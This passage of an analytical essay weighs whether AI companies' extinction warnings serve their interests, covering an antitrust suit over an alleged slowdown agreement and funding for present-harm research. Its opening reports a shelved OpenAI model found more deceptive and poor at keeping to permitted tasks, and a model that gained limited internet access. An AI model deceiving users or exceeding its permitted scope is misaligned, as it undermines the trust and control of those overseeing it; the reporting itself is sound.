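Some of the companies' actions in September 2026 cost them money, which makes those actions better evidence than their statements. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

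The episode shows that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. A company that used safety only as advertising would have had little reason to give up a product launch. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since releasing a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the company published what it had expected to earn from the model, it would be clearer how much money it was willing to lose for safety.

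On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). No court has upheld this accusation, which differs from the charge about licenses. Licenses would keep new companies out, whereas an agreed slowdown would spare the leading companies the expense of racing one another while their customers waited longer for better models.

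The plaintiffs' difficulty is that American antitrust law doesn't prohibit competitors from saying or doing the same thing unless they agreed to it, and the executives made their remarks in public. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. That request might help the plaintiffs because it could suggest that he wanted to coordinate, but it could also suggest that he was unwilling to do so without permission. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

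A lawsuit that survives its early stages can force companies to hand over internal messages, which would be the best available record of motive. Messages showing that executives privately discussed how a slowdown would protect their lead would confirm much of what the critics suspect, while frightened emails between executives would count against it. The share price falls of 14 September can't show motive. Nvidia sells chips and SoftBank holds a stake in OpenAI, and a slowdown could hurt a chipmaker while helping the companies that buy its chips.

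Whether the warnings led to rules that favor large companies is a separate question, and an easier one to study than motives. One could compare what each new AI law costs large and small developers, and check who lobbied for the clauses that cause the difference. There was little federal law to examine in September 2026. Choe reported that President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, because he worried about losing the country's lead over China.

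### Money and attention for present harms

The experiments on public opinion didn't reliably show that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, but they couldn't show where money and legislators' time go. Bourne believes that emotional hype draws attention, policy support and investment away from socially useful AI and from research that exposes AI's harms, but she gives no figures.

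Events in the months after the 2023 letters offer her little support. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The summit at Bletchley Park is a better example for the critics, since three of its four discussions of risk related to existential danger. The British organizers had said in advance that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with problems such as bias.

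Organizations that work on present harms still raised money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, got $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before anyone signed a letter.

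Google searches show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Interest in algorithmic bias and in AI ethics was higher after the publicity in spring 2023 than before it. In a statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden cause drives both kinds of interest, which is doubtful because daily news coverage of AI could have driven both.

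The critics' best evidence is the amount of money behind the warnings. Freethink and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation both trace much of the organized concern about extinction to a few very rich donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and, before his conviction for fraud, Sam Bankman-Fried. By their accounts, these donors and others in the effective altruism movement have given hundreds of millions of dollars to research, scholarships and think tanks. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. That is well over twice what the ten philanthropies jointly pledged, and nearly 400 times the Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League.

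An imbalance on this scale must affect who can hire researchers, visit legislators and answer a reporter's call. The Naumann Foundation calls SB 1047 perhaps the best example of the donors' political influence, though the governor vetoed the bill. Freethink is right that reporters should ask who funded a warning, as they would for a study of sugar.

The imbalance doesn't show that one cause took money from the other, because the donors might not have paid for work on biased software instead. Moskovitz also gives heavily to global health, so if concern about AI displaced anything in his budget, it may have been malaria prevention. The Future of Life Institute received its cryptocurrency a year before ChatGPT came out, so the publicity of 2023 can't have attracted the donation.

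Lennard argues that the people who profit from AI are likely to be the same people who profit from investment in AI safety. Some of them are, since Anthropic sells AI and employs many safety researchers. But safety funding is too small next to the money in AI to be much of an incentive. Even at Nvidia's mid-2023 value of $1 trillion, a fall of 3.4 percent would have cost its shareholders $34 billion.

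A more revealing test came in 2025, when governments lost interest in catastrophe. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, politicians should then have paid more attention to those harms. But the Naumann Foundation reports that the Paris successor to the British safety summit was called an "AI Action Summit", the new American administration put competition with China first, and the European Commission began looking for digital rules to relax only a year after the EU had adopted its AI law. Attention to both kinds of danger seems to have fallen. Competition with China may explain all of it, so this doesn't prove that attention to one kind increases attention to the other, but it is evidence against the idea that politicians have a fixed amount of worry about AI and merely shift it from one danger to another.

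The foundation still holds that panic distracts from bias and privacy. It also suggests that the backlash arose partly because no superintelligence appeared. If so, exaggerated warnings could harm the regulation of present dangers by discrediting the people who ask for rules, even if the warnings never drew attention away from those dangers.

Warnings of extinction were louder than ever in the autumn of 2026, but candidates for Congress still talked mostly about other things. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), politicians of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But speeches don't show whether the warnings divert staff and money, which are scarcer, from other problems. Settling that would require records of why foundations turned down applicants, how many hours committees spent on each subject, and how many people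 a regulator assigned to discrimination cases before and after it set up a team for catastrophic risk.
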